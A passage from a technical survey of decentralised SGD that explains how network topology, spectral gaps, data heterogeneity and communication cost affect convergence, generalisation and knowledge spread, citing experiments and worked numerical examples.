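The sum runs over all n eigenvalues, including the one that equals 1. The decay γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how long old noise stays relevant. At γ = 0 only direct neighbours help, so a node on a ring has an effective number of neighbours of 3, counting itself. As γ approaches 1, which corresponds to very small learning rates, the effective number approaches n for every connected network. This is why topology can seem not to matter in an analysis that only covers small learning rates.

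A decay of 0.951 best fitted the CIFAR-10 experiments of Vogels and colleagues. With that decay, our 16-node networks have 16 effective neighbours when fully connected, 8.6 in a ring and 3.4 in a star. An outer node of the star gives its own model a weight of 15/16, so very little of its noise averages out in each round.

Those experiments used 32 machines and measured the training loss after 2,500 steps, with the learning rate tuned for each topology. The star had a larger spectral gap than the ring (0.031 against 0.013), yet it did worse and could not use large learning rates. To see how far noise spread, the researchers saved a partly trained model, trained it for another 100 steps, and repeated this 100 times. They used the correlations between the machines' models to estimate the number of effective neighbours, which was 5.1 on the star, 13.9 on the ring, 29.4 on a torus and 31.3 on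 a hypercube, where each machine has five neighbours. The best sparse networks came close to the fully connected one. A second experiment, with 64 machines and clothing images from Fashion-MNIST, gave similar results.

So topology can affect the early phase of training even when nodes hold similar data. This partly conflicts with the overlapping curves reported by Neglia and colleagues, and the learning rate may be one reason. When the data were randomly divided, their selection rule gave the same rate for every topology, so the denser networks did not benefit from being able to use a higher one.

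A practical drawback of the effective number of neighbours is that γ depends on the task and the learning rate. Takezawa and colleagues point out that this dependence also makes it unclear whether the resulting bound improves on the standard one.

### Why all the eigenvalues count

Takezawa and colleagues were the first to improve the standard bound without adding assumptions. They start from the fact that each node draws its own random batches, so the noise is independent across nodes.

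The slowest pattern on the 16-node ring requires eight adjacent nodes to err in one direction and the other eight to err in the opposite direction. Independent noise produces this only by chance, and on average it has the same squared size in each of the n patterns.

One round of averaging multiplies the squared size of pattern i by λᵢ². Noise that entered one round earlier has shrunk by λᵢ⁴, noise from the round before that by λᵢ⁶, and so on. Adding up all these remainders gives λᵢ² + λᵢ⁴ + λᵢ⁶ + …, which equals λᵢ²/(1 − λᵢ²). The mean squared distance between the nodes' models and their average therefore depends on:

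**(1/n) · Σ λᵢ²/(1 − λᵢ²), summed over every eigenvalue except λ₁ = 1**

In the new bound, this average multiplies σ² in the disagreement part, and the rest of the formula stays the same. The standard bound uses the largest of the fractions instead, as if all the noise always fell into the slowest pattern. The data-difference term still depends on the gap, because differences between datasets are not independent random noise.

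The usual proof method tracks only the total disagreement from round to round, so it loses information about which patterns the disagreement is in. Takezawa and colleagues also track how much disagreement would remain after one, two, three or more extra rounds of averaging, which separates the patterns that fade quickly from those that fade slowly.

The next table compares the largest fraction with the average. The figures are our own arithmetic, using the eigenvalues from the previous section.

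| Topology | Largest, 16 nodes | Average, 16 nodes | Largest, 64 nodes | Average, 64 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Star | 7.3 | 6.4 | 31.3 | 30.3 |
| Ring | 9.1 | 1.5 | 155 | 7.4 |

Taking the average improves the ring's result greatly because only two of its 16 eigenvalues are as large as 0.949. The next two are 0.805, which lowers the fraction from 9.1 to 1.8. Averaging hardly helps the star, because 14 of its 16 eigenvalues equal the worst one, 15/16. A 64-node star is about five times better than a 64-node ring by the spectral gap alone but about four times worse by the average, which matches the order Vogels and colleagues measured with 32 machines. On Lian and colleagues' 16-machine ring with links between opposite machines, the average is only 0.46.

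Plain neighbourhood averaging speeds up the star but makes its common model noisier, because the hub's gradient noise also carries its influence weight of about 35%. When noise is independent, the variance of a weighted mean is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. This sum is 0.149 for the 16-node star, compared with 0.0625 for equal weights, so the common model is as noisy as if only 6.7 nodes had contributed equally. This effective number of nodes never exceeds nine, however large the star is.

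### What the new bound predicts, and what it leaves open

For large networks, the change shortens the transient times that Takezawa and colleagues derive for neural networks with similar data:

| Topology | Standard bound | Full-spectrum bound |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | n⁷ | n⁵ |
| Torus | n⁵ | n³·log²(n) |
| Hypercube | n³·log²(n) | n³ |

They used numerical calculations to estimate how the averages grow. For the ring, the sum can be calculated directly, and the average is about n/8 − 0.57, which confirms that it grows in proportion to n.

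By the same formulas, the transient time of the 16-node ring falls from about 340,000 rounds to 8,900, while that of the 16-node star falls only from about 216,000 to 165,000. These figures are in units of L·F₀/σ² and leave out constant factors. They are useful for comparing topologies and bounds, but they do not predict the length of a real run.

An n⁵ transient time is still far too pessimistic for experiments in which the ring keeps up from the start. One reason is that the learning-rate part of the bound still contains p and would by itself give n⁵ on the ring. The proof requires a learning rate of at most p/(5L), or about 0.02/L on the 16-node ring. People train with larger rates than this, so Vogels and colleagues' objection still applies.

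For convex losses, Takezawa and colleagues prove that training converges even on a disconnected network if all nodes have the same data. Each node reaches the minimum, but only as fast as it would if it trained alone. This can fail for neural networks, because separate nodes may converge to different local minima, and the average of their models may not be near any minimum.

### Tests of the full-spectrum bound

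To separate the effect of the spectral gap from that of the other eigenvalues, Takezawa and colleagues trained on MNIST with 200 nodes that all had the same data. They started with the mixing matrices of a line, a ring and a torus. In each matrix, they kept the eigenvalue 1 and the next largest in absolute value, set all the others to one chosen value, and rebuilt the matrix. This produced sets of matrices with the same spectral gap but different averages. Each node used one image per step, and they tuned the learning rate for every matrix and repeated each run three times.

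The final loss rose with the average even though the gap stayed the same, and this also happened on CIFAR-10. A theory that uses only the gap would predict no change, so the result is good evidence that the other eigenvalues matter. It is weaker evidence about real networks, because a matrix rebuilt this way generally connects every pair of nodes and can even contain negative weights.

In their other test, which was closer to ordinary practice, they trained LeNet, a small image-recognition network, on Fashion-MNIST with 25 nodes in several ring-based topologies. Test accuracy fell as the average rose, whether the nodes held similar or different data. The result for different data is a little surprising, since the part of the bound that covers data differences depends on the gap.

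Palmieri and colleagues compared five topologies of 30 nodes on MNIST, again with similar data:

- a fully connected network;
- a ring;
- a random network in which every node has four neighbours;
- a network with a few well-connected hubs;
- a network with the same number of links as the hub network, but placed at random.

The test loss and accuracy curves were almost indistinguishable across topologies. Nodes averaged with their neighbours using equal weights, so the well-connected nodes in the hub network had much more influence than others. This made no visible difference, presumably because those nodes had the same kind of data as the rest.

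The conditions of this test favoured agreement. Each node computed its gradient on all its local data, which removes the noise from random batches, and took one gradient step between averaging rounds, with a low learning rate of 0.01. The researchers note that when two nodes with the same model draw separate batches of size B, the expected squared difference between their gradients is 2σ²/B, where σ² is the variance for a single example. Smaller batches could therefore make topology matter more. The datasets were tiny (the paper lists ten images per node), MNIST is an easy task, and each curve comes from a single network and a single division of the data. The five topologies also did not include a star, for which both the average and Vogels and colleagues' experiment suggest trouble.

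### Accuracy on unseen data

The bounds so far describe how well training reduces the loss. A model can fit its training data closely and still do worse on new data, and the difference between the two losses is its generalisation error. Theorists often bound this error by studying stability, which is how much replacing one training example would change the trained model. If the change is very small, the model cannot depend much on the particular examples used to train it.

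Early stability analyses reached different conclusions about whether topology affects generalisation. In 2020, Richards and Rebeschini studied the version of decentralised SGD in which nodes take the gradient step before averaging. For convex losses, they found the same bound on generalisation error as for centralised SGD, whatever the network. Several later papers studied the version that averages first and linked sparse networks to worse generalisation. For example, Sun and colleagues' 2021 bound has an extra term that grows as the spectral gap shrinks, and more data does not reduce it. *Topology-aware Generalization of Decentralized SGD* (2022) concludes that generalisation improves as the spectral gap grows, and that on rings and grids it gets worse as the number of nodes increases.

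*Improved Stability and Generalization Guarantees of the Decentralized SGD Algorithm* (Le Bars, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) showed that this contrast came from the proofs, not from the order of the two steps. The proofs in the later papers were designed to control the disagreement between nodes, which is necessary for proving that training converges but not for proving stability.

Their argument compares two training runs that are identical except for one example on one node. Suppose that node has k examples and picks one at random in each round. It picks the replaced example with probability 1/k, and the two runs then move apart by at most 2ηK, where K is the largest possible length of a gradient. Averaging passes this difference on to other nodes, but with doubly stochastic weights it cannot increase the total. For a convex loss and a small enough learning rate, the gradient steps do not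 increase it either. Averaged over all the examples that could have been replaced, this gives:

**generalisation error ≤ 2·K²·η·T/M**

T is the number of rounds and M is the number of training examples in the whole network. The bound has no term for the topology. For non-convex losses, Le Bars and colleagues obtain a bound that is slightly weaker than the one for centralised SGD and also has no topology term.

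The result holds even if the nodes never communicate. An isolated node in a group of 16 learns from only a sixteenth of the data. The generalisation error here compares its loss on new data with its training loss, which is measured on all 16 datasets, and 15 of those are also new to it. The two losses are therefore close, but both may be high. So a small generalisation error doesn't mean the model is accurate, and poor communication raises the training loss instead.

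The learning rate in this proof must also stay below a limit proportional to the smallest weight that any node gives its own model. That weight is 1/3 on the ring but only 1/16 on the 16-node star and the fully connected network, so the limit is stricter for the denser, fully connected network than for the ring. Wang and colleagues list a bound from 2026 without this restriction. They allow each of a node's examples to depend on the one before, as happens in some recommendation systems. Their generalisation bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√M and have no topology term for either order of the steps. *Unveiling High-Probability Generalization in Decentralized SGD* (2026) continues this work with bounds that hold with high probability rather than on average.

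Bounds without a topology term describe the worst case over many possible losses and datasets, so topology may still matter in particular cases. Le Bars and colleagues also derive a finer bound for convex losses that accounts for how training proceeds. It suggests that a poorly connected network can sometimes generalise better when noise is low.

By contrast, *Unveiling the Power of Multiple Gossip Steps* (2025) analyses training with several averaging rounds after each gradient step and derives a bound that improves with more averaging and a larger spectral gap. The bound improves because it includes the optimisation error, which measures how far training still is from the best fit to the data, and better averaging reduces that error. The result is therefore compatible with the bounds of Le Bars and colleagues, which replace the actual gradients with their largest possible size and so do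 not reflect how well training has gone.

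## What changes when nodes hold different data?

When nodes hold different data, a ring learns more slowly than a fully connected network. Bellet, Kermarrec and Lavoie (2021), in *D-Cliques*, trained a simple linear classifier on MNIST over several topologies. The topology made almost no difference when every node had all the digits in equal shares. When the mix of digits varied strongly between nodes, the ring and the grid learned much more slowly, while the fully connected network learned about as fast as before. The ring and the grid slowed down even though the nodes averaged their models after every gradient step.

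### Why disagreement keeps coming back

When nodes hold similar data, their models differ mainly because they train on different random batches, and these differences partly cancel over time. If the data differs between nodes, each node's gradient updates move its model towards the one that best fits its own data, in roughly the same direction every round.

Suppose each of 16 nodes trains a model consisting of one number. The best value is +1 for eight nodes and −1 for the other eight, so the best value for the whole network is 0. A node's gradient is its current value minus its own best value, and the learning rate is 0.1. If all nodes start at 0, the network's best value, one gradient step still moves eight of them to 0.1 and the other eight to −0.1. Averaging shrinks this difference, the next gradient step widens it again, and after many rounds the two effects balance.

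The next table gives the typical (root-mean-square) distance from 0 after averaging with Metropolis–Hastings weights. The values follow directly from the update rule. A node training alone would end at a distance of 1.

| 16-node network | Remaining distance |
|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0 |
| Ring, the two kinds of data alternate | 0.03 |
| Ring, eight neighbouring nodes of each kind | 0.59 |
| Star, any arrangement | 0.58 |

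The two rings have the same links, weights and spectral gap, and differ only in which nodes hold which data. When each kind of data sits in a block of eight neighbouring nodes, the differences between nodes mostly form one long wave around the ring, which shrinks by only 5% per round. When the two kinds alternate, both of a node's neighbours hold the other kind, so one round of averaging removes most of the difference. No arrangement helps on the star, because an outer node averages only with the hub and gives it little weight.

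A lower learning rate reduces the disagreement but slows training. At a rate of 0.01, the blocks on the ring still leave a distance of 0.14.

In this example, the mean of all 16 values stays at 0, the right answer, because the nodes' losses all curve equally. Neural network losses do not, so the average of the gradients computed at 16 separate models differs from the gradient at the mean model. Disagreement between the nodes can therefore also push the mean in a wrong direction.

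### Why the squared gap remains in the bound

The standard bound divides the gradient noise σ² by p = 1 − λ², but the data difference ζ² by p². The square comes from how repeated pushes add up.

Suppose that different data push the models apart by ηζ in every round, always in the pattern of disagreement that averaging removes most slowly. Each round of averaging shrinks the earlier pushes by a factor of λ, but they all still point the same way. Their lengths therefore add up to ηζ·λ/(1 − λ), and the squared disagreement scales as 1/(1 − λ)². Noise pushes the models in a new random direction each round, so only the squared lengths add up, and the squared disagreement scales as 1/(1 − λ).

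The full-spectrum analysis by Takezawa and colleagues improves only the noise part, because nothing forces data differences to spread over all the patterns as independent noise does. The resulting limit on disagreement is:

**mean squared distance from the average ≤ 24·η²·ζ²·(1 − p)/p² + 3·η²·σ²·(1/n)·Σ λᵢ²/(1 − λᵢ²)**

The sum excludes the eigenvalue 1, as before. The next table lists the noise factors from the previous section beside the data factors, (1 − p)/p².

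| Topology | Noise factor, 16 nodes | Data factor, 16 nodes | Noise factor, 64 nodes | Data factor, 64 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Star | 6.4 | 60 | 30 | about 1,000 |
| Ring | 1.5 | 92 | 7.4 | about 24,000 |

The ring has the lower noise factor at both sizes, but the star has the lower data factor, and the gap in data factor grows quickly with the number of nodes. By the same formulas, a ring's transient time is proportional to n¹¹ when the nodes' data differ and n⁵ when they are similar.

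Takezawa and colleagues see the dependence on the gap as a fundamental limitation of decentralised SGD, not a weakness of their proof. The blocks on the ring support this view, since the disagreement there is real and large. But the data factor describes the worst placement of the data, and the alternating ring shows that a real network can be far from that.

Takezawa and colleagues cite evidence that real datasets often differ less than theorists assume. They also point out that a large enough model can fit every node's data perfectly, which makes all local gradients zero at the solution even though the datasets differ. For convex losses, the data-difference term in the bound measures gradient differences only at the solution, so it is then zero.

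### Making each neighbourhood resemble the whole

An operator who can choose the links can connect nodes that hold different data. After one round of averaging, a node has in effect taken a gradient step on the combined data of its neighbourhood. In a grid where each node holds examples of only one digit, a neighbourhood of five nodes covers at most five of the ten digits, and the step favours those.

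D-Cliques, the topology that Bellet and colleagues propose, divides the nodes into small groups whose combined data resemble the whole network's. Each group is a clique, meaning that all its members link to one another, and only a few links connect different cliques. The method builds the cliques in three steps:

1. It divides the nodes into cliques at random.
2. It picks two cliques at random and looks for pairs of nodes whose exchange would reduce the cliques' total skew. The skew is the sum, over all classes, of the absolute difference between a class's share in the clique and its share in the whole network.
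3. It carries out one of these exchanges, chosen at random, and repeats the search with other cliques.

With ten equally common digits, a clique that lacks one digit and has another twice has a skew of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

The links between cliques introduce a small bias of their own. Suppose one link joins two cliques of ten nodes, and each node within a clique holds a different digit. A node at the end of that link gives itself and each of its neighbours a weight of 1/11. If the node across the link holds the digit 3, then 3 counts twice and every other digit once. Bellet and colleagues therefore have nodes average gradients only within their clique and average models with all their neighbours. This doubles the number of messages, but it also makes momentum usable. Momentum is a common technique that speeds up training by reusing the direction of earlier steps. Without this change, it can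 stop training from converging when nodes hold different data.

In a 1,000-node network divided into cliques of ten, with one link between every pair of cliques, each node has nine links inside its clique and an average of 9.9 outside it. That is 18.9 links per node, 98% fewer than the 999 in a fully connected network. The number of messages falls by 96%, to 37.8 per node per round. Training converged at a similar speed to the fully connected network on MNIST with a linear model and on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network. A sparser pattern of links between the cliques saved another 22%. Similarly, 16 nodes with four kinds of data could form four cliques of four joined in a ring, which takes 28 links instead of the 120 needed to connect every pair of nodes.

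The method requires the proportion of each class on every node, and it corrects only for differences in those proportions. It would not distinguish between two hospitals with the same mix of diagnoses but different scanners. It also cannot help where trust or distance determines the links.

In 2023, Le Bars, Bellet and colleagues turned the idea behind D-Cliques into a general measure called neighbourhood heterogeneity. It compares the weighted average gradient in each node's neighbourhood with the overall gradient, whereas the usual measure, ζ², compares each node's own gradient with the overall gradient. On the alternating ring from the example, the squared difference under the new measure is 1/9 at every node. It averages 0.78 on the ring with two blocks and 0.82 on the star. ζ² is 1 in all three cases, so it cannot distinguish a good placement from a bad one. Le Bars and colleagues used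 their measure to derive convergence bounds and choose topologies. Dandi, Koloskova and colleagues (2022) instead kept the links fixed and adapted the averaging weights to the data. Takezawa and colleagues expect such measures to improve the data-difference term only marginally in general, and they expect the term to still depend on the gap.

### Correcting the updates

Other methods leave the links alone and change what the nodes exchange. In gradient tracking, each node keeps an estimate of the whole network's gradient and uses it instead of its own gradient. The estimate starts as the node's own gradient. In each round, the node does the following:

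1. It takes a step along its estimate and averages the resulting model with its neighbours' models.
2. It computes its own gradient at the new model.
3. It averages its estimate with its neighbours' estimates, then adds the change in its own gradient since the previous round.

With doubly stochastic weights, the mean of all the estimates always equals the mean of the nodes' current gradients. In the example with +1 and −1, the local gradients at the right answer are −1 and +1, but their mean is 0. If the learning rate is small enough, the estimates also settle at 0 on any connected network, so the models stop changing and the disagreement disappears. Topology still affects how long this takes. Nodes also send twice as much data, because they exchange estimates as well as models.

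Edge-consensus learning places a constraint on every link that the two nodes it connects should hold the same model. Each node stores a correction for each of its links. The corrections keep changing while the two models differ, until they offset the tendency of different local data to push the models apart. Each node sends its neighbours the same amount of data as in plain averaging.

Takezawa, Niwa and Yamada (2022), in *Communication Compression for Decentralized Learning with Operator Splitting Methods*, compared this method with decentralised SGD on eight nodes. In the runs with different data, each node had only eight of the ten image classes, chosen at random. The nodes took five gradient steps between exchanges. These are the test accuracies on a ring:

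| Method | Fashion-MNIST, similar data | Fashion-MNIST, different data | CIFAR-10, similar data | CIFAR-10, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised SGD | 84.1% | 79.4% | 72.8% | 70.8% |
| Edge-consensus learning | 84.4% | 84.5% | 72.6% | 72.7% |

When nodes held different data, decentralised SGD's accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and 2 points on CIFAR-10, while the corrected method's accuracy did not fall. Both methods were still less accurate than a single machine trained on all the data, which reached 88.7% on Fashion-MNIST and 75.7% on CIFAR-10.

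The Fashion-MNIST test was repeated on a chain, a ring, a ring with twice as many links and a fully connected network. When nodes held similar data, all methods performed about equally well on all four networks. When their data differed, decentralised SGD lost accuracy, while edge-consensus learning stayed at about the same level on every network. A version of edge-consensus learning that compresses its messages also beat decentralised SGD on all four, including the fully connected one. This is probably because nodes drift apart during the five local steps before they average, which full connectivity does not prevent. However, the nodes' data differed only mildly in these tests, and with eight nodes even a chain mixes fairly quickly.

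Another correction, D², uses differences between successive models and gradients to cancel the effect of different data. Yuan, Alghunaim and Huang (2023) proved for convex losses that D² depends less on the spectral gap than decentralised SGD does. RelaySum passes running sums of models along a tree so that every node's model eventually counts equally. In 2025, Liang, Chen and colleagues developed gradient tracking for mixing matrices in which only the rows have to sum to one.

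### Whose data reach the other nodes

Convergence bounds describe the network as a whole, so they do not show whether what only a few nodes have seen is learned by the others. *Impact of network topology on the performance of Decentralized Federated Learning* (Palmieri, Boldrini and colleagues, 2024) tested this on MNIST with 100 nodes. All nodes had images of the digits 0 to 4, but only ten had images of 5 to 9. The other 90 could exceed about 50% accuracy only by learning from the models they received.

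The ten nodes were either the best connected or the least connected in the network. The researchers used scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have many links and most nodes have few, and random networks with the same number of links but no pronounced hubs. When the hubs of a scale-free network held the extra digits, the other nodes learned them quickly, regardless of how many links the rest of the network had. When the least connected nodes held them, the other nodes did much worse. In the sparsest random network, some nodes were barely above 50% after 200 rounds.

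Palmieri and colleagues explain this with two effects. A hub averages many models, so a single model that recognises the extra digits has little effect on the average. They call this dilution. The hub then sends its own model to many neighbours, which makes their models more like its own. This helps if the hub has the extra digits and hurts if it doesn't.

*The Effect of Network Topologies on Fully Decentralized Learning* (Palmieri, Boldrini and Valerio, 2023), an earlier paper by the group, states that knowledge from poorly connected nodes spreads better in a less connected network. Its results support only a narrower claim. In the sparsest random network, a few ordinary nodes escaped the influence of the well-connected ones and eventually matched the nodes that had all the digits. With more links, no ordinary node did so, but average accuracy across the network rose.

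In the 2024 experiments, extra links also raised the average when the least connected nodes held the extra digits, even though some hubs got worse. The researchers used algebraic connectivity to explain which type of network did better in this case. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, a matrix with the nodes' degrees on its diagonal and −1 for every link, and it is small when a network is nearly split in two. The network with the higher value did better in both the sparsest pair (scale-free, 0.61 against 0.40) and the densest pair (random, 8.1 against 4.7). In the middle pair, the random network did better although the values were practically equal (2.99 and 3.00). Algebraic connectivity therefore does not fully explain the results, and dilution at the hubs is a plausible reason for the remaining difference.

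### How strongly a rare class counts

In their 2026 analysis, Palmieri and colleagues put numbers on dilution. They consider a task with two classes, one of which is present on every node and the other on a single node. That node has influence weight π, and the rare class makes up a share s of its data. The strength of the rare class's pull on the common model, relative to that of the common class, is about:

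**R = r · π·s/(1 − π·s)**

Here r is the length of the rare class's gradient divided by that of the common class's. The formula assumes that the common class's gradients are nearly the same on all nodes.

In a fully connected network of N nodes, π is 1/N, so R falls roughly in proportion to 1/N even with perfect mixing. The experiments used two MNIST digits. Each node had ten images of the common digit, and one node also had ten images of the rare one, so s = 1/2. The table applies the formula to these experiments and to the 16-node networks, with r = 1 and equal-weight averaging over each neighbourhood.

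| Network | Node with the rare class | Influence weight | Relative pull R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 30 nodes | any | 0.033 | 1.7% |
| Fully connected, 100 nodes | any | 0.010 | 0.5% |
| Scale-free, 30 nodes | 18 neighbours | 0.134 | 7.2% |
| Scale-free, 30 nodes | 2 neighbours | 0.021 | 1.1% |
| Fully connected or ring, 16 nodes | any | 0.063 | 3.2% |
| Star, 16 nodes | hub | 0.348 | 21% |
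| Star, 16 nodes | outer node | 0.043 | 2.2% |

The formula predicts a pull 3.4 times as strong with 30 nodes as with 100. In the experiments, the larger network did learn the rare digit more slowly. When the researchers stretched the time axis of the 30-node curve by a factor of 3.4, the two curves nearly coincided. They treat this comparison as exploratory because the formula describes the pull on the model, not the time needed to learn. Giving the special node more images of the rare digit also sped up learning and shortened the initial phase when accuracy hardly changed.

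Nodes in the scale-free network learned the rare digit faster than nodes in a fully connected network when the hub held it, but more slowly when a node with two neighbours held it. Comparing these two placements is more informative than comparing either with the fully connected network, because the links, weights and eigenvalues were the same in both placements, whereas the fully connected network also mixes faster. As in the group's test with similar data, each curve comes from a single run, so the typical size of these effects is uncertain.

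Part of the dilution comes from the data and the node weights rather than the network. In the 30-node experiment, 10 of the 310 images show the rare digit, so it would make up 3.2% of a pooled dataset. Decentralised SGD weights every node equally here, regardless of how many images it has, which reduces the rare digit's share to 1.7%. A fully connected network has no more links to add, so only different weights could raise that share.

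### Communities with few links between them

Having few links between groups of nodes can be a larger obstacle than having a low degree. In another experiment from their 2024 study, Palmieri and colleagues divided 100 nodes into four communities of 25 and gave each community two digits that no other community had. The probability of a link between two nodes was 50% or 80% within a community and 1% between communities. The next table summarises the accuracy in the 50% case, averaged over the digits.

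| Community | Links to other communities | Accuracy on its own two digits | Accuracy on the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 99.8% | 7.9% |
| 2 | 15 | 98.4% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 24 | 99.7% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 18 | 99.7% | 0.2% |

Nodes learned almost nothing from other communities, even though every community had at least 15 links to the others. With gossip averaging alone, these links would be enough for all nodes to eventually agree. But each node also trained on its own two digits in every round, which pulled its model back towards them. Denser communities learned even more slowly from outside, because a model that arrived over one of the few external links was averaged with more models from inside the community.

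The pattern was the same when nodes trained for five passes over their data between exchanges instead of 100, so the high number of passes does not explain the result. The number of external links does not fully explain the differences either, since community 1 had fewer than community 3 but did better. When the researchers rotated the digits among the communities, the results changed with the digits, so it also matters which classes a community holds.

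In *Topology-Aware Knowledge Propagation in Decentralized Learning*, Sakarvadia, Hudson and colleagues (2025) found the same obstacle when only one node held unusual data. They divided 33 nodes into three communities and varied the probability of a link between nodes in different communities from 0.9% to 90%. Knowledge from the unusual data spread less when the communities were more separate.

### Giving well-connected neighbours more weight

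Sakarvadia and colleagues' main experiments used scale-free networks of 33 nodes, at three levels of density. Training lasted 40 rounds, and each node made five passes over its local data per round. The researchers repeated every run with three random seeds on four image datasets and one dataset of number sequences. All nodes had similar data, except that one node also had unusual examples. For images, the researchers stamped a red square onto 10% of that node's pictures and labelled them all as the same class. Throughout training, they measured how well each node's model had learned to link the square to that class.

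The unusual data spread less well than the ordinary data under all the standard averaging rules. The researchers placed the unusual data on each of the four best-connected nodes in turn, and the data spread less well from the fourth than from the first. This fits Palmieri and colleagues' results, but the experiment did not test peripheral nodes, because even the fourth-best-connected node of 33 is fairly central.

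As a remedy, Sakarvadia and colleagues let each node give more weight to well-placed neighbours. One version uses a neighbour's degree. The other uses its betweenness, which measures how often the node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes. For a score Rⱼ, node i gives neighbour j the weight:

**Wᵢⱼ = exp(Rⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(Rₖ/τ)**

The sum covers node i and all its neighbours. The temperature τ, set to 0.1 in the experiments, determines how strongly the weights favour high scores. Compared with the usual rules, this weighting raised accuracy on the unusual data by 123% on average, without reducing accuracy on the ordinary data.

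The new weights even beat equal averaging over a fully connected network, which may be because equal averaging dilutes the marked images. In a fully connected network of 33 nodes, these images get 10% of 1/33 of the total weight, or 0.3%, whereas a hub with a large influence weight can give them far more. Larger scale-free networks learned less of the unusual data with equal weights, but size made little difference between 8 and 64 nodes with the new weights.

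The method can give too little influence to data on poorly connected nodes, a weakness these experiments could not reveal because they placed the unusual data only on well-connected nodes. On the 16-node star, the hub has 15 links and each outer node has one. Even if degrees are divided by 15 so that scores lie between 0 and 1, a temperature of 0.1 gives the hub about 11,000 times the weight of an outer node. The outer nodes then almost copy the hub, and the hub almost ignores them. The hub's influence weight rises above 99.8%, so data on an outer node hardly count. A higher temperature would make this less extreme, but any rule that favours hubs reduces the influence of other nodes. Such a rule also helps corrupted data on a hub to spread, as Sakarvadia and colleagues warn.

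When all nodes have the same degree, as in a ring or a fully connected network, weighting by degree is the same as equal averaging. Sakarvadia and colleagues found that it helped little in networks whose nodes had similar degrees. In those networks, the unusual data spread less well as the number of nodes grew, whichever weights the nodes used.

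## What does a dense network cost, and can a sparse one do as well?

A denser network needs fewer rounds to spread information, but each round takes more communication. In decentralised SGD, every link carries two models per round, one in each direction. A fully connected network of 16 nodes therefore sends 240 models per round, while a ring sends 32.

### Messages per round and the busiest node

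The total number of messages determines how much data the network carries, but the length of a round often depends on the load on the busiest node, because its neighbours have to wait for it. The star has the fewest links a connected network can have, yet its hub sends 15 models and receives 15 in every round, as many as each node in a fully connected network.

The next table gives these loads for 16 nodes. The last column is the number of models sent per round multiplied by the number of rounds that gossip averaging with Metropolis–Hastings weights takes to cut disagreement to 1%.

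| Topology | Models sent per round | Sent by the busiest node | Rounds to 1% | Models sent in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 240 | 15 | 1 | 240 |
| Star | 30 | 15 | 72 | 2,160 |
| Ring | 32 | 2 | 89 | 2,848 |
| Ring with links between opposite nodes | 48 | 3 | 30 | 1,440 |
| Server star | 30 | 15 | 1 | 30 |
| Ring all-reduce | 30 | 1.875 | 1 | 30 |

If the nodes had to agree almost completely, the ring would send about twelve times as many models as the fully connected network. Sparse networks save communication in training only because the nodes can learn while their models still differ.

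Ring all-reduce gives every node the exact mean with an eighth of the fully connected network's traffic. But each round takes 30 successive transfers, and one slow or broken machine holds up all the others. The nodes also see only partial sums, not each other's models, so they can't use defences that compare different neighbours' models.

### Accuracy per round, per hour and per byte

Papers often plot accuracy against the number of rounds, which favours dense networks because it ignores how long a round takes. Suppose the model has 100 million parameters of four bytes each, and every node has a connection of one gigabit per second in each direction. Sending the model once takes 3.2 seconds. In each round, a node on the ring needs 6.4 seconds to send its model to its two neighbours, and a node in the fully connected network needs 48 seconds to send its model to the 15 other nodes.

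If the gradient step takes 10 seconds, the ring completes about 3.5 rounds in the time the fully connected network needs for one. If the nodes train for 10 minutes between exchanges, the fully connected network's rounds are only 7% longer than the ring's. Whether a topology is a good choice can therefore depend on how long the nodes train between exchanges.

In 2023, Dhasade and colleagues measured accuracy against rounds, time and bytes. They ran 256 nodes as separate processes on 16 machines, with the CIFAR-10 classes divided unevenly among the nodes. They compared a ring, a fixed network with five neighbours per node, a fully connected network, and a network in which a coordinator drew five new random neighbours for every node in each round.

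After the same number of rounds, the fully connected network was the most accurate and the ring was the least accurate. But the fully connected network took nearly three times as long as the others. Given equal time, the network with changing neighbours was almost as accurate as the fully connected one, with 51 times less communication.

The factor of 51 is the ratio of 255 neighbours to 5, so it applies when both networks run the same number of rounds. If the sparse network uses its shorter rounds to run three times as many, it still communicates about 17 times less. The threefold slowdown is specific to this cluster, and would be closer to 51-fold on slower connections, where communication takes up most of a round.

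Nodes can also reduce communication by sending only part of their models. Dhasade and colleagues tried this on the fixed five-neighbour network, with each node sending 10% of its parameters. One method picked the parameters at random, while the other, Choco-SGD, ranked them by importance and corrected for what it left out. Both did much worse than sending whole models for the same number of rounds, and both needed more communication to reach the same accuracy. The researchers attribute this to the combination of many nodes and data that differs between them, and note that most tests of such compression use few nodes with similar data.

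### Exponential graphs

A ring mixes slowly because all its links are short. Exponential graphs, which Ying, Yuan and colleagues analysed for neural network training in 2021, add longer links, each twice as long as the one before. With the 16 nodes arranged in a circle, each node sends its model to the nodes 1, 2, 4 and 8 places ahead. Every distance up to 15 is a sum of some of these four numbers, so a model can reach any node in at most four steps.

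If each node gives weight 1/5 to its own model and to each of the four it receives, the second-largest eigenvalue has absolute value 0.6, so ten rounds are enough to cut disagreement to 1%. With 64 nodes, each node sends to six others, and 14 rounds are enough.

The one-peer version is cheaper still, because each node uses only one of these distances per round. It averages its model equally with the one it receives:

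1. In round one, each node receives the model from one place behind, and then holds the mean of two nodes' values.
2. In round two, it receives the model from two places behind. That model is the mean of two other nodes' values, so the result is the mean of four.
3. In round three, the distance is four and the result is the mean of eight.
4. In round four, the distance is eight and every node holds the exact mean of all 16.

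Each round doubles the number of nodes included in each node's mean, so averaging over all n nodes takes log₂ n rounds when n is a power of two. For 16 nodes, this takes 64 messages in total, compared with 240 in the fully connected network.

With 12 nodes, the four rounds would still add up 16 values, counting four nodes twice, so the result would not be the exact mean. Takezawa, Sato and colleagues solved this problem in 2023 with a family of networks whose connections change between rounds and which reach the exact mean for any number of nodes.

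During training, the nodes never agree completely because every round adds new gradients. But the four distances can come in any order, so any four consecutive rounds spread a gradient step equally across all 16 nodes. The remaining disagreement therefore comes only from the three most recent gradient steps.

### Changing neighbours at random

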